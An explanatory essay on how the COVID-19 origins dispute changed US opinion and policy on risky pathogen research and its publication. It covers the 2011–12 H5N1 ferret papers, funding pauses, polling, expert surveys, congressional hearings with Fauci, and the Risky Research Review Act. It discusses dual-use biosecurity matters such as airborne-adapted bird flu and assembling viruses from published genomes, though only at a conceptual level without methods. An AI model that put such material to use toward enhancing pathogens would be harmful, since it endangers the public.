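# How the COVID-19 origins debate changed opinion on publishing risky pathogen research

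## Risky pathogen research and the publication question before COVID-19

Research on dangerous pathogens ranges from collecting viruses in bat caves to altering them in a laboratory to find out what would make them spread. Virologists alter them to learn which changes to watch for in nature and which vaccines to prepare. The work carries two separate risks. A laboratory worker may catch the altered virus and carry it outside, or someone far away may repeat the published method years later to do harm. Until 2020, weighing these risks was mostly left to specialist committees. The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory then made it a partisan issue, above all in the United States.

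That dispute tends to conflate three decisions: whether anyone should do a given experiment, whether a government should fund it, and whether to publish the results. A laboratory that is refused government funding may still be free to go ahead with private or foreign money. Someone can also consistently think that an experiment was too risky to do and that, now it is done, public health officials should see the data.

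Gain-of-function research literally means any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, including harmless routine work such as engineering bacteria to produce insulin. In this debate, the term means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The standard example is altering a bird flu virus so that it spreads between mammals. Senator Rand Paul and the government scientist Anthony Fauci later argued in public about which experiments the term covers. Since 2025, US policy has barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

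Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. In 2001, for instance, Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, reserved the term in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) for work reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that others could "directly" misapply. Without the word "directly", the definition could cover almost any biology, since almost any could help a weapon-maker somehow.

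An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists finished publishing in 2005, helps vaccine researchers but could also help someone rebuild the virus. Better laboratory airlocks and training would not reduce this risk.

### The H5N1 ferret papers

The debate over publishing risky pathogen research intensified in the autumn of 2011 over two manuscripts about the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus rarely infected people and did not pass easily between them, but it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both groups had produced mutated viruses that could spread through the air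 between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, had paid for the work, and the government asked NSABB to review the manuscripts before publication. Board members thought the main finding was important as a warning, but that the details would enable others to make an airborne strain. They proposed publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would allow someone to replicate the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (December 2011). The government passed this on to the authors and editors as a non-binding request, and promised to work on a secure channel for sharing the rest with people who had a legitimate need.

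Board members defended the request in a commentary in both journals. They wrote that spreading the methodology widely was not "a responsible action" in this case, the Canadian newspaper Red Deer Advocate reported. The journals and research teams tentatively agreed to withhold the methods if the promised channel was set up. Fouchier's colleague Albert Osterhaus told reporters that the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre.

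Other virologists objected partly because they saw papers as a way to let others duplicate the findings. Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University made this argument in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* and said that letting security override this purpose would set a dangerous precedent for all of biology. Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, made the practical point that knowledge of the mutant virus might speed the development of treatments. Countries where H5N1 circulated in poultry had the most immediate use for the data, and everyone else's preparations depended on the virus samples those countries shared. In a statement included in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012), the World Health Organization (WHO) worried that the research could undermine the international framework for pandemic flu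 preparedness, which was then less than a year old.

In February 2012 WHO convened a technical meeting at which the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. The meeting supported publishing both papers in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The researchers revised their manuscripts, and NSABB voted again in late March. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

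The majority favoured openness by default. It would restrict a result only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant near-term danger, or if the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. It judged that the revised papers met neither condition, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne between ferrets. NSABB also cited new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance of wild strains, and it feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information they needed.

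The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses were about as harmful as the natural strain he had started from, which made the data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because natural strains might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from the ones that mattered, and the surveillance systems of the day could not catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. The vote therefore depended largely on two questions of fact, how dangerous the ferret-adapted virus was and how soon anyone could use the warning. The two camps were closer on principle, since even the majority said that details that would help someone make a virus both lethal and airborne should stay out of the paper.

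On 20 April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that the government accepted the board's advice, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

### Why the question moved to funding

Redaction failed partly because the promised channel for sharing the methods was not ready in time. Without a lawful way to give the details to a health ministry in Asia while withholding them from everyone else, the only options were to publish them in full or not at all. NSABB called the need for such a mechanism urgent, expected more sensitive results "in the very near future", and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Under a 1985 presidential directive, US agencies leave unclassified basic research unrestricted and rely on classification where they need secrecy. Classification works badly for a manuscript from Rotterdam that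 editors and referees have already read. Fouchier had also described his findings at a conference in Malta months before the board gave its advice. A competent reader can also tell that the attempt is worth making just from the finding everyone agreed to publish, that H5N1 can become airborne among mammals.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* later asked why nobody had flagged the research earlier. The board itself had said that institutions should identify such problems early in a project, well before a paper is written. In March 2012 the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to look for dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to voluntarily halt this type of experiment, and the halt lasted about a year.

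In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed two accidents that added to the pressure to restrict risky pathogen research. It had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had shipped out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Neither accident involved gain-of-function work, but both had happened in laboratories with a reputation for care. That October the White House announced that the government would fund no new projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. SARS and MERS are caused by coronaviruses, the family to which the COVID-19 virus belongs.

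The argument during the pause was mainly about how likely an accident was. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers who favoured a moratorium, published an estimate. They multiplied the chance that someone in a high-containment laboratory becomes infected, about 0.2% a year, by the chance that a contagious flu strain would then spread widely, which they put at 5% to 60%. This gave a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Given the deaths such a pandemic could cause, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million people per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied with figures for the precautions in his own laboratory and arrived at less than one such event in 33 billion years. Much of the gap arose because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of ordinary laboratories, while Fouchier used the design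 of an exceptional one. The record seems the safer guide, since accidents tend to come from failures that a laboratory's designers did not anticipate.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a standing review system. It covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning agents likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent after someone had increased one or both traits. When NIH judged that a proposal might create or use one, it referred the proposal to a departmental committee, which weighed risks against benefits before the project could be funded. The committee also considered whether the researchers would communicate their results responsibly. Publication was now one of several things officials considered before funding an experiment, and the system gave them no new power to stop a paper. Very few projects ever reached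 the committee, and once the pandemic began, people disputed whether this was because such work was rare or because NIH read the definition narrowly.

### The dispute over where COVID-19 came from

There are two main hypotheses about how COVID-19 began. The natural spillover hypothesis is that the virus passed from animals to people without any involvement of research, probably from bats by way of another species sold at a market in Wuhan. The lab-leak hypothesis is that the pandemic began with a research-related accident, most often said to have happened at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

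In February 2020, 27 prominent scientists writing in *The Lancet* condemned "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who helped organise the letter, ran a group that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March, "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine*, called laboratory scenarios implausible. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable hypotheses and asked for a proper investigation.

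US intelligence agencies remain divided. ODNI (2023), the office that coordinates them, reported that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure, while the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident. According to PolitiFact, four of these bodies held the natural view with low confidence in 2021. The FBI holds its view with moderate confidence and the Energy Department with low confidence, according to Medical Brief. The CIA was undecided in 2023 but now leans towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence and without new intelligence, according to *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025). ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), issued under new leadership, described a leak from Wuhan as the widely held view but gave no confidence level.

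WHO's advisory group of 27 experts concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests spillover (WHO, 2025). Both hypotheses remain open because China has not shared the early patient sequences and laboratory records that WHO requested. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026) repeated in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that certainty is impossible without more data.

Policymakers can set rules for risky research without knowing how the pandemic began. A confirmed leak would be the worst research accident in history, but it would not by itself prove the case against gain-of-function work, because the leak hypothesis includes the possibility that a scientist caught an unaltered virus while sampling bats. Almost all the US intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered. A confirmed spillover would not change the risk of laboratory accidents. ODNI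 knew of no incident at Wuhan that set off the pandemic, but assessed that some researchers there had probably handled SARS-like coronaviruses without adequate precautions at least some of the time. Those probable lapses are a reason for stricter rules under either hypothesis. Spillover would also support the old argument for studying which animal viruses could jump to people, though a sceptic may fairly reply that years of such study did not prevent this pandemic.

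Neither hypothesis involves someone using a published paper to cause harm. The origin of COVID-19 therefore bears directly on which experiments to do and fund, but only indirectly on which results to publish, in that the pandemic showed how much damage a single contagious virus can cause.

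## How opinion moved among the public and scientists

Since 2020, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but only a few times whether they want to restrict virus research. Those few polls suggest that belief in a laboratory origin is not a reliable measure of support for restrictions.

### Belief in a laboratory origin

In May 2020, 54% of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that the virus originated in a Chinese laboratory. The share was 59% in mid-2021 and 66% in March 2023 (YouGov, 2023). By late May 2025 it had fallen to 57%, with 17% calling the idea false and 25% unsure, according to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*. The three later figures combine the answers "definitely true" and "probably true". YouGov describes the 2020 figure only as people who said it was true, so comparisons with that year are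 the least reliable.

Most Americans already believed in a laboratory origin when prominent scientists were still dismissing it, a year before a letter in *Science* called both a laboratory and a natural origin viable. Over five years, the share who believed in a laboratory origin rose by 12 points and then fell by 9, and the net rise of 3 points is about the margin of error of a single poll. Official findings seem to have made little difference. In 2023, YouGov found similar percentages before and after the news that the Energy Department leaned towards a leak.

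Belief that the virus came from a laboratory fell overall between March 2023 and May 2025, while the gap between the parties widened. The share holding that belief dropped from 53% to 40% among Democrats but only from 85% to 81% among Republicans. In April 2025, the Trump White House launched a website naming a Chinese laboratory as the true origin. Some Democrats may have dropped the idea once it became the administration's official position, although polls of different people at different times cannot confirm that.

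The question also groups together people with very different suspicions. In March 2023, two-thirds of Republicans and 35% of Democrats thought someone had released the virus on purpose. That belief gives people a reason to be angry with China but little reason to want tighter rules for a flu laboratory in Wisconsin.

No 2026 poll appears to have repeated the question about the virus's origin. Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) found that 63% of likely voters surveyed that May thought US officials had probably helped to cover up China's role in the pandemic, down from 66% three years earlier. The cover-up question is a poor substitute for the origin question, because 53% of Democrats suspected a cover-up, well above the share who believed in a laboratory origin a year before.

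### Support for restricting the research

In June 2021 a Hill-HarrisX poll asked 950 registered voters to choose between continuing medical research with viruses in an attempt to find cures, even if this might create more deadly mutations, and stopping it, even if vaccines and cures came more slowly. Continuing was the choice of 67%, and stopping of 33%. Schulte reported in *Poll* that majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (58%) favored continuing. The wording probably raised support for continuing, since both options presented the research as a route to cures. The pollsters seem to have offered no "not sure" answer, because the two shares add up to 100%.

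Four years later, YouGov asked 1,140 adults about "restricting gain of function research on pathogens and toxins that could increase their harmfulness" and found 34% in favour, 43% against and 22% unsure (*Policy Support*, 2025). Republicans favoured restriction by a net 14 points and Democrats opposed it by a net 40, while independents were almost evenly split.

That poll ran from 7 to 9 May 2025, just after President Trump signed an order against dangerous gain-of-function research on 5 May. YouGov listed the question with other administration proposals, such as reopening Alcatraz as a prison and taxing foreign films. Someone who had never heard of gain-of-function research could easily have guessed that the administration wanted to restrict it and answered accordingly. Even so, only about half of Republicans supported restricting the research, while they backed reopening Alcatraz by a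 net 39 points.

About a third of respondents in each poll wanted to stop or restrict the research. The questions differ too much for the similar totals to prove that opinion stayed the same, but they don't suggest that the public as a whole turned towards restriction. The difference between the parties is clearer. Most Republicans and most Democrats chose the same answer in 2021, but in 2025 Republicans leaned towards restriction while Democrats opposed it by about three to one.

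After the March 2023 poll on origins, the campaign group America's New Majority Project predicted in *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* that widespread belief in a laboratory origin would make Americans more likely to support a ban. The two YouGov polls of May 2025 suggest a weaker connection. Even if every supporter of restriction also believed in a laboratory origin, about 23% of adults would have believed this without supporting restriction.

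Many people who answer these questions know little about the research. In the May 2026 survey by Rasmussen Reports, 38% of likely voters said they were familiar with gain-of-function research, including 15% who were very familiar, and 55% said they were not. Half of Republicans said they were familiar with it, compared with 30% of Democrats. Even respondents who know the term may mean different things by it. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found nearly 20,100 biomedical papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract and judged that only 145 appeared to describe dangerous work. A well-informed person could oppose restricting gain-of-function research in general and still want to ban the ferret experiments.

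Public unease about risky pathogen research existed before COVID-19, and it depends heavily on what people have just read. *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 552 people in the United States and Australia, 77% of whom had not heard of dual-use research of concern. At the start, 36% found it acceptable, 28% found it unacceptable and the rest were unsure. After they read background information and case studies, 44% found it unacceptable. This 16-point rise in opposition within a single survey was larger than the rise in belief in a laboratory origin between 2020 and 2023.

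### What experts think about the origin

Scientists who study viruses and epidemics mostly favour a natural origin. The best evidence for this is an anonymous survey run for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, and published as *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024). Of the 1,138 experts invited, 168 from 47 countries gave usable replies, nearly all of them virologists and epidemiologists. On average, they gave natural spillover a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. The median for spillover was higher, at 90%, because a minority of doubters pulled the average down. About one in five put the chance of something other than natural spillover at 50% or more.

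The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who replied may not be typical. The organisers also left out countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as not free, including China, to protect respondents from official pressure. In *Specialist Opinion*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, pointed out another weakness, which he found in the survey's methods section. The organisers had listed eight studies and asked respondents which ones they knew. One of the eight did not exist, yet 33% said they were familiar with it. This suggests that many respondents answered carelessly, though it does not show that they were ignorant of virology.

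Wain-Hobson also thought the survey had uncovered a silent minority who would speak up if promised anonymity. That is possible, but nobody has asked experts the same questions under their own names for comparison.

The experts were more likely than the public to connect the pandemic's origin with policy. If investigators confirmed a research accident, 74% of the experts would change their views on how to prevent the first human infections, compared with 46% if investigators confirmed spillover. When asked to assume an accident, they most often proposed more oversight and regulation, especially of laboratory safety procedures. Nearly all who made specific suggestions wanted stronger measures, whichever origin they were asked to assume. In their closing comments, 18 experts called for tighter controls on handling dangerous pathogens, while 10 warned against safety rules that would stifle research.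 These answers concern pandemic prevention in general, so they don't show whether the experts supported gain-of-function experiments or publishing them.

### The argument among scientists

In January 2023, with a new Congress expected to hold hearings, 156 virologists published a joint defence of their field, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that gain of function is an ordinary laboratory method that has produced cancer treatments and a COVID-19 vaccine. The virologists wrote that very few experiments could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and that those few already went through strict review. They said some of these experiments had given useful warnings by showing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and that bat coronaviruses threatened people. They accepted that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits and that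 someone must be able to stop such work. They wanted scientists with the relevant expertise to make those decisions, with Congress providing oversight but not legislating. They also blamed a "small but vocal group" for mixing up laboratory safety with the unsettled origin of COVID-19.

David Bahry, a biologist at Carleton University, replied that the virologists were defending risky research by pointing to the benefits of safe research, such as the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which nobody had worried would start a pandemic. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, went through the virologists' own list of useful experiments and found that none of those that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an approved medical product. The bird flu and bat coronavirus experiments had not prevented COVID-19 either. He allowed that basic research can have benefits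 nobody foresees, and asked virologists to make that case openly to the public. His reply works well against the list of products but less well against the argument about warnings, since a warning can be correct even if governments fail to act on it.

In *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues from Tanzania and Bangladesh asked who should write the rules, rather than what the rules should be (Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker, 2024). They pointed out that a pandemic could hit poorer countries hardest, while any vaccine or drug from the research would reach most people there last. Virologists have a financial stake because the rules affect funding for their own studies. Yet when the White House consulted on new rules in 2023, it particularly sought comments from the institutions and researchers it would be regulating.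 Eyal and colleagues added that most microbiologists gain nothing from loose oversight, since only a few laboratories do the contested work and the whole discipline shares the suspicion it attracts.

The virologists argue that experts should make the decisions because the science is complex. That is a good reason to have virologists estimate what an altered virus might do, but it gives them no special standing to say how much risk people in Dar es Salaam or Dhaka should bear.

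Supporters of tighter review also criticised the 2023 consultation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) and 22 individual signatories wrote that its questions about the burden on scientists could lead officials to undervalue protecting everyone else. In 2022, Thomas Inglesby, the centre's director, and Marc Lipsitch had also been among six authors who called in *Science* for stronger oversight.

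Lipsitch doubts the scientific value of the riskiest experiments as well as their safety. "There's a big element of randomness in evolution," he said in 2024, as quoted in Czopek's *What the heck is ‘gain-of-function’?* (2026). NSABB's dissenters had raised the same doubt about the ferret mutations. Felicia Goodrum, first author on the virologists' statement, told Czopek that much gain-of-function research has vast benefits and very little risk, and that existing safeguards stop high-risk work with little benefit.

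Tighter review can come close to a ban. Lipsitch, for example, thinks the benefits of this research do not outweigh the potential risks, and a review board that agreed with him would approve very little of it. Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues also questioned whether the work was needed in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (2022), arguing that nobody had adequately checked what benefits it had brought.

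Scientists with differing views found some common ground at a workshop held by the American Academy of Microbiology. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's findings, including that research on infectious agents is necessary and that the contested experiments are a very small fraction of biological research.

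### Changed minds or louder camps

Most of the leading participants had taken sides long before COVID-19. Lipsitch and Inglesby favoured a moratorium in 2014. David Relman, who wrote the 2022 call for stronger oversight with them, was among the dissenters when NSABB voted on the ferret papers, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Michael Imperiale, who signed the virologists' statement, sat on the same board. He joined its first call for redaction, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

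The audience for the debate changed more than the arguments did. Experts had conducted the dispute largely in technical language, as The New Atlantis describes, but it became more public and more bitter. The visible change therefore comes more from existing camps growing louder than from scientists changing sides. However, the people who sign letters and testify are a small, committed group. No survey seems to have followed the same scientists from before 2020, so a quieter shift among the rest could have gone unnoticed.

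### Opinion on publishing the results

No public poll appears to have asked whether journals should publish the results of risky pathogen research. A National Academies survey published in 2009 asked US life scientists about possible safeguards, including restrictions on publication and the removal of certain methods. Nobody seems to have repeated those questions since the pandemic, so there is no measure of whether opinion on publication has changed.

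Defenders of virology accept some limits on publication. Goodrum and colleagues described how staff at the American Society for Microbiology's journals flag worrying manuscripts during screening. The editor in chief then discusses the risks and benefits with other experts before deciding whether to publish.

Two critics went further at a Senate hearing in August 2022 (U.S. Senate, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*, 2022). One of them, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said that published gain-of-function research provides "step-by-step recipes". According to the conservative magazine The Federalist (2022), he said someone could use one of these to build a pandemic pathogen from synthetic DNA for well under $10,000.

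Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the argument to natural viruses. In his view, the danger lies in publicly identifying a virus as capable of causing a pandemic, even if scientists have not altered it and their laboratory is secure. If they collect a virus from a bat, show in the laboratory that it could probably spread among people, and publish its genome, anyone with the right skills can assemble it. Esvelt estimated that 30,000 people with doctorates in the United States alone could do so.

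If Esvelt is right, removing the methods from a paper would not help much, because someone could make the virus from its name and published genome. The surest protection would be to avoid the experiments that identify such viruses, so his objection to publishing is also an objection to doing them. His argument does not depend on how COVID-19 began. Proof that it spread from animals would even encourage the research that worries him, the search for animal viruses that could jump to people.

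The main objection is that people trying to prevent a pandemic need the same information. Imperiale gave Czopek the example of watching for the H5N1 mutations in the wild, which NSABB's majority had also cited in 2012. Another objection is that Esvelt's figure counts people able to make a virus, and hardly any of them would want to. But it would take only one who did, and publishing helps only if surveillance works and governments respond. Esvelt's case is strongest for a virus with no vaccine and no outbreak to track, because defenders could do little with the information. It is weaker for a virus like H5N1, which is already circulating in animals and which health authorities are watching.

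The most prominent dispute over a single paper since the pandemic began was mainly about whether scientists should have done the experiment. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. They had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. In mice of a type highly susceptible to the virus, the hybrid killed 80% of those infected, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all.

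Critics called the experiment gain-of-function research because the hybrid was deadlier than Omicron. The university answered that the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain. NIH asked why nobody had told it about the experiment in advance. The university said that it had paid for the experiment itself, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved it. The preprint made the methods public before any journal could have screened the paper and withheld them. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in January 2023.

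## Congressional hearings and the Risky Research Review Act

In Congress, a single grant turned the debate over where COVID-19 came from into a debate over what research the US government should fund. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that Anthony Fauci led from 1984 to 2022, paid EcoHealth Alliance, Peter Daszak's New York non-profit, about $3.75 million over five years to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed $598,611 of this to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to *Fauci hearing fact-check* (2026) on the physician Céline Gounder's website. If the pandemic began with an accident at the institute, American taxpayers might have helped pay for the research that led to it.

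### The Paul–Fauci exchange of July 2021

In May 2021 Fauci told the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. At a Senate health committee hearing on 20 July, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, cited a 2017 paper as proof that it had. Its authors included Daszak and Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's work on bat coronaviruses, and NIH had partly funded the research.

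The researchers had given a bat coronavirus called WIV1 the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses, about which little was known. The spike attaches to a cell and lets the virus in, so changing only the spike let them test what each one could do. Roll Call's *Experts weigh in on risky Wuhan study that Fauci, Paul debated* explained that the hybrids could infect human-like cells with ACE2, the receptor to which the spikes bind. Scientists do not think this experiment produced the COVID-19 virus.

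Paul used the everyday meaning of gain of function and asked how making an animal virus spread more easily to humans could not count. Fauci used the government's definition and said qualified people "up and down the chain" had judged that the grant fell outside it. The 2014 funding pause, which covered only certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, was still in force when the paper came out. The rule that replaced it that December was even narrower.

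Experts disagreed about whether the experiment was gain-of-function research. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, said Paul was wrong because unaltered WIV1 could already infect humans. Stephen Goldstein, a virologist in Utah, noted that some of the hybrids were less infectious than WIV1. Angela Rasmussen, then at Georgetown University, added that experiments on cells in a dish cannot show whether a virus would spread among people or make them ill. But Richard Ebright of Rutgers University called the work "unequivocally" gain-of-function research. Edward Hammond, a biosafety activist, thought the work qualified because the hybrids might have turned out more infectious or more lethal. David Relman of Stanford University thought the experiment was risky regardless of the label, because nobody could predict what the hybrids would do.

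Paul got a better example in October 2021, when Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, disclosed that mice infected with another WIV1 hybrid made under the EcoHealth grant had become sicker than mice infected with WIV1 itself. Tabak wrote that the experiment still fell outside NIH's definition because the bat viruses "had not been shown to infect humans". Koblentz had defended Fauci for nearly the opposite reason. The two statements are compatible only if infecting human cells in a laboratory counts as different from infecting a person.

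The grant required EcoHealth to report immediately if a virus grew ten times better than expected. EcoHealth did not, and NIH received the notice about two years later. Even a good definition of risky research would have been of little use to officials who did not know the results.

Both men could therefore claim to be right. The mouse experiment produced a gain of function in the ordinary sense, but NIH had not classified the work as gain-of-function research under its own rules. Fauci erred by making a categorical denial without saying which meaning he meant. *Fauci hearing fact-check* concludes that this opens his wording to criticism but does not establish that he knowingly lied.

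In January 2023 NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, called the definitions then in force "too narrow". It recommended that they cover moderately as well as highly dangerous pathogens, and require either transmissibility or virulence, rather than both. By May 2025 the health department's committee had received only four projects in more than seven years. It had three of them modified, and one was not funded.

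### From the pandemic's origin to research rules

In August 2022, a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held the first of these hearings to focus on gain-of-function research in general. Ebright testified that the risks of such research "almost always" outweighed its benefits. He and Kevin Esvelt also warned about what people could learn from published results, a subject mostly absent from later hearings.

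Republicans won control of the House of Representatives that November and used a select subcommittee on the pandemic to investigate the virus's origin and NIH's oversight. In May 2024, Tabak told the subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the regulated sense. Fauci kept to the regulatory definition when he testified the following month. The subcommittee's final report, in December 2024, concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory accident in Wuhan and criticised US oversight of risky research as inadequate. The evidence it gave for a leak was circumstantial, and the Democratic members issued a separate report disputing the majority's work. The investigation also led the health department, in January 2025, to bar EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

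In the summer of 2024, the Senate Homeland Security Committee also moved from discussing the virus's origins to discussing research rules. In June it heard scientists argue about the evidence on where the virus came from. In July it held a hearing on oversight of high-risk virus research, one day after Paul introduced his bill.

Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, told the July hearing how much the debate about dual-use research had changed. In *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024), she recalled that people had widely agreed the experiments were important and had argued mostly about whether to share all of the methods. They usually concluded that limiting publication faced too many obstacles, including open-records laws and the need for others to reproduce results. By 2024, senators were asking mainly whether the experiments deserved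 public money.

### The hearing of July 2026

Paul became chairman of the Homeland Security Committee in 2025 and summoned Fauci to testify on 29 July 2026. Fauci declined more than 100 times to answer, invoking his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. He said Paul wanted any testimony that might help put him "behind bars".

Fauci did not answer, so the hearing consisted mostly of Paul's argument. The transcript in CNN's *Live Coverage of Senate Hearings with Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026) shows Paul moving from the Wuhan hybrids to Ron Fouchier's airborne bird flu. He said more than 200 scientists in the Cambridge Working Group had objected both to funding Fouchier's work and to publishing it, because it was a "roadmap" for making a bioweapon. But the group formed in 2014, two years after the paper came out, and mainly called for curtailing such experiments until someone had assessed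 the risks.

Paul also mentioned bird flu's high death rate in people. He did not mention that none of Fouchier's ferrets died after catching the altered virus through the air, although ferrets did die when researchers put high doses directly into their windpipes.

Paul also asked whether the Wuhan work should have had more scrutiny "whether you call it gain of function or not". This was a better question than the one he pressed in 2021, because an experiment that falls outside the definition can still be risky. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the hearing made one man a scapegoat and would deter other scientists from public service. He said nearly 20 congressional committees had already examined the pandemic.

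On 6 August the committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress, a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026) reports an 8–7 vote on party lines, while Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reports 8–5. Paul argued that Fauci had nothing to fear from answering, because President Biden had pardoned him for any federal offences from January 2014 to 19 January 2025. But the pardon did not cover anything he might say at the hearing. Barbara McQuade, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told Greene that this gave Fauci a strong defence, though another law professor thought the effect of a pardon on the right to silence was unsettled.

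A contempt resolution normally goes to the full Senate, where this one would have needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. Paul said he would take it straight to the Justice Department instead. Doubts among Trump administration officials had stalled the case by late August, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026). The department had not announced a decision by 21 September, when Brandenburg (2026) argued against a prosecution in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*.

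A separate case did produce a conviction. In August, David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to plotting to conceal federal records about research on the pandemic's origins, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). Hiding this information from the public gave Congress another reason to demand openness from health officials.

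Public confidence in Fauci fell after the hearing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found in April 2026 that 55% of US adults were somewhat or very confident that he had provided trustworthy public health information. The figure had stayed between 54% and 58% for more than a year before it fell to 50% in a survey of 1,904 adults from 4 to 17 August. The hearing and its coverage are therefore a plausible cause, although the survey could not separate their effect from that of other news. Fauci was still 12 points ahead of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The question was only about trust in Fauci, and people may change their minds about him without changing their views on virus research.

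### How the Risky Research Review Act would work

Paul's bill would move the decision about what counts as risky from NIH to a new independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Other agencies would need the board's approval before funding high-risk research. The steps below follow the March 2025 text of the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025).

The bill defines high-risk research as any experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a high-consequence pathogen, or any dual-use research of concern on such a pathogen. Thirteen kinds of experiment automatically count as dual-use research of concern, including those that make a pathogen harder to detect or more resistant to treatment.

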